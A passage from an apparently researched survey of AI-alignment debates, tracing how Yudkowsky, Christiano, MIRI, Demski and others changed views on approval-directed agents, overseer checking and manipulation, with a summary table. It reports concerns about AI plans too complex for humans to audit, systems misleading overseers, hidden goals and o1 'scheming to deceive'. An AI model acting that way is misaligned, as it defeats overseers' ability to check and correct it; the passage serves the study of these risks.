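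In a series of written conversations that MIRI arranged in late 2021, Yudkowsky sounded less hopeful about research in general. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that people might use AI systems that only propose plans for humans to carry out, or systems that help with alignment research. Yudkowsky answered that any system able to do such important work would already be dangerous, because a plan powerful enough to save the world would also be powerful enough to destroy it, even if humans carried it out.

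His example was a superintelligence that designs molecular machines. It would have to issue megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what they were all for. He had objected in 2015 that an overseer might endorse something fatal by mistake, and he now applied that objection to an overseer with no realistic prospect of understanding the proposal. Rohin Shah, who also took part, agreed that powerful plans require dangerous kinds of reasoning. But he thought that if humans carried out the plans, a system would need to be more intelligent to cause a catastrophe, because its plans would have to be complicated enough to mislead those humans. That might give people time to do something decisive before any system became that intelligent.

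Yudkowsky also repeated his complaint that optimists keep their proposals vague. He argued that they imagine a powerful system when asked how useful it would be, and a weak one when asked how safe it would be. In 2018 he had told Christiano that he could not find a single version of amplification in which everything worked at once.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* of June 2022, which Christiano answered, includes manipulation among its reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make systematic errors, and that a machine which perfectly learned and maximised their ratings would kill them. This claim is broader than his objection to approval direction, since it concerns ratings that people actually enter. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He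 expected them to fail because they had no such textbook and would not get a second try. In 2018 he had guessed that problems like hidden side effects might add two years to a project, so he had become much more pessimistic about what people could achieve in time, although his arguments had changed far less.

### MIRI's turn to policy

In his replies to Yudkowsky's 2018 essay, Christiano called work on topics such as decision theory "procrastinating on the key difficulties". MIRI later abandoned much of its own technical programme, though not because it had adopted Christiano's. In December 2020, it reported that research it had begun in 2017 and kept mostly private had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

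In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its first aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. MIRI said it would continue some technical work, but had become more pessimistic that the work would succeed in time unless governments secured a delay.

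In the announcement, MIRI reported a change in its programme and in its estimate of its chances of success, but took no position on approval direction. Not all of MIRI's staff stopped thinking about corrigibility, as Max Harms's proposal a few months later shows. The turn to policy did move MIRI further from Christiano in one respect, because his programme always aimed to make safe systems that could compete with unsafe ones, and MIRI now wanted governments to stop that competition.

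### Demski on language models

Abram Demski came closest of the participants to saying that events had favoured the other side. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, he wrote in an online discussion that progress in language models pointed towards Christiano's side of some debates with Yudkowsky, but that he would have to think harder to specify which ones.

Demski gave a fairly specific reason for changing his mind. He had often used examples of machines that misinterpret their instructions, such as the one that fills the world with paperclips, and he knew Yudkowsky's reply that an advanced AI would understand what people meant and not care. He would have expected it to be hard to build a system that understood requests and cared about them as well as GPT-4 did. This fits Christiano's claim that even a crude model of people rules out the most absurd errors, although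 Demski did not mention that claim.

Demski conceded that alignment was easier than he had expected at this level of ability, but he did not think it was easy or solved. He took Yudkowsky to be talking about strongly superhuman AI, and agreed that getting values into a system's goals becomes harder as the system gets cleverer. He wasn't sure it made sense to call GPT-4 honest or deceptive. He was less reassured by o1, which he thought people could see "actively scheming to deceive".

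In a 2017 exchange on Facebook, Buck Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's view, wrote that the systems of the day would not be much help in amplification. He wrote that they would need better attention, memory and planning, and that optimization daemons would come with those additions. Christiano asked anyone who held this view to say exactly what could not be done. Language models have since acquired much of what Shlegeris listed, and people routinely use them to break questions into parts. But no one has shown whether today's models contain the hidden goals that were supposed to come with those abilities, so the models are evidence against only half of his guess.

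There is less evidence about the other participants. Soares argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities would at some point spread to new situations much faster than its good behaviour, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky made their case to general readers. Armstrong co-founded a company to work on extending human concepts and values to unfamiliar situations, which fits his earlier conclusion that corrigibility depends on knowing what people value. No known statement from 2025 or 2026 shows Christiano, Taylor, Armstrong or Dai reconsidering whether approval-directed agents would manipulate people. The clearest recent work revisiting the idea is by Steven Byrnes, who had no part in the original proposals.

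| Claim | Position in 2015–2019 | Later position | Source for the later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer can learn what an agent knows | Christiano: hard, but no reason yet for great pessimism; shared weights might help | Unsolved in the worst case, and shared weights might produce a human simulator (2021–2022) | Christiano and colleagues; *Prizes for ELK proposals* |
| An overseer can detect subtle manipulation | Christiano: ask the AI what it is trying to achieve | Narrow ELK will not detect it; use the average of many possible selves (2021) | Christiano and colleagues |
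| People will recognise the danger in time | Christiano: a clear enough case would persuade many not to build unsafe AI | There may be no strong consensus until the danger is already serious (2022) | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* |
| Research can make powerful AI safe in time | Yudkowsky: amplification does not work as it stands, but Christiano deserves more money | People will probably fail for lack of knowledge and second chances (2022) | Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* |
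| Technical research should come first | MIRI: yes | Policy and communication come first (2024) | MIRI's strategy announcement |
| It is hard to make an AI care about what people mean | Demski: yes, even at modest levels of ability | Easier than expected at the level of GPT-4, but still hard for superhuman AI (2024) | Demski's online comment |
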